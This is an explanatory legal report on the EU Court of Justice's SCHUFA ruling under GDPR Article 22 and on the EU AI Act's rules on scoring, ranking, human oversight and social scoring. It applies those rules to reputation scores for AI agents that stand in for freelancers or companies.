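A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

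Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time in its SCHUFA ruling.

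The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant before any bank employee saw it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

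Such scoring is prohibited unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever controls the data, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself rule that the scoring was unlawful.

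The ruling affects where human authority should sit. Suppose a marketplace rejects almost every translator that scores below 0.85. An employee who confirms each rejection adds little without knowing how the rating body arrived at a score of 0.84. If the score concerns a person, a reviewer at the rating body must be able to examine and change it.

The ruling does not cover every score. If the importer's agent treats a score as one factor among several and often hires low-scoring translators, producing the score may not count as a decision. A rating body might not know which of its customers use scores this way. It could ask customers in their contracts how they use its scores, or offer human review to every individual it scores.

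### When is an agent's score a score of its owner?

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only human beings, so Agent B has no rights under it. But the regulation defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Scoring an agent can mean profiling its owner in all these ways if people can connect the two.

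| The agent | Is the score in effect about a person? |
|---|---|
| A large company's translation agent | Usually not, because it describes the company's software |
| A freelance translator's agent, listed under her name, whose drafts she corrects | Probably, because it partly measures her work |
| An agent whose credit limit depends on whether its owner repays | Probably, because it partly measures the owner's reliability as a borrower |
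| Ten agents whose complaints appear together under one individual's name | Probably, because it measures how that individual runs them |

These apply the definition to new cases, and the Court has not ruled on them. A company with a single owner is harder to classify because a record of the company may reveal a good deal about the owner.

A record that follows the legal owner is more likely to count as a record of a person than one that follows a key. Keeping complaints and unpaid debts separate from ratings of a software version would also let the record keeper give the owner's information stronger protection.

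### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act adds duties for whoever builds or uses high-risk AI systems, including those intended to assess "the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). A credit limit that depended only on a company's finances would fall outside this category. ClawCredit is a less clear case, because its limits are for agents but a person repays the debt.

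An AI system that ranks people for work can also be high-risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a platform that uses AI to rank self-employed service providers for consumers. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because the ranking affects who gets future work. The same rule might cover a marketplace that ranked freelancers' agents if choosing the agent in effect meant choosing the freelancer.

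The European Commission would generally leave a system that compares offers outside the high-risk category, even if a self-employed person made one of them, unless the system in effect evaluated or selected that person. The importer's buying agent could therefore compare the price and delivery time of three translations with less legal risk than it could compare the three owners' records.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each score, so reviewing a sample of scores and the severe cases might satisfy it if the overseers had real power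 to intervene.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A plain Beta formula may be too simple to count as an AI system under the Act, but using it is still automated processing under the GDPR.

The EU AI Act bans social scoring by AI systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. A marketplace that declined a freelancer's agent because late translations had lowered its score would be using the score in the setting it came from. If a landlord's AI system refused the freelancer a flat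 because of the same score, the ban could apply.

This is a reason to be cautious about a single reputation that follows an agent everywhere. Ruan wants to synchronise agents' standing across the whole system so that no organisation has its own version. For an agent that stands in for an identifiable person, separate records for separate purposes would be safer.

These rules have different starting dates because the EU changed the timetable. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

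| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk credit scoring and ranking for work, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the Omnibus did not suspend the bans already in force. Until December 2027, a freelancer in the EU who loses work because of an agent's score would therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling. A company in the same position would have neither, and its right to a human reviewer would depend on its contract with the marketplace or the rating body.
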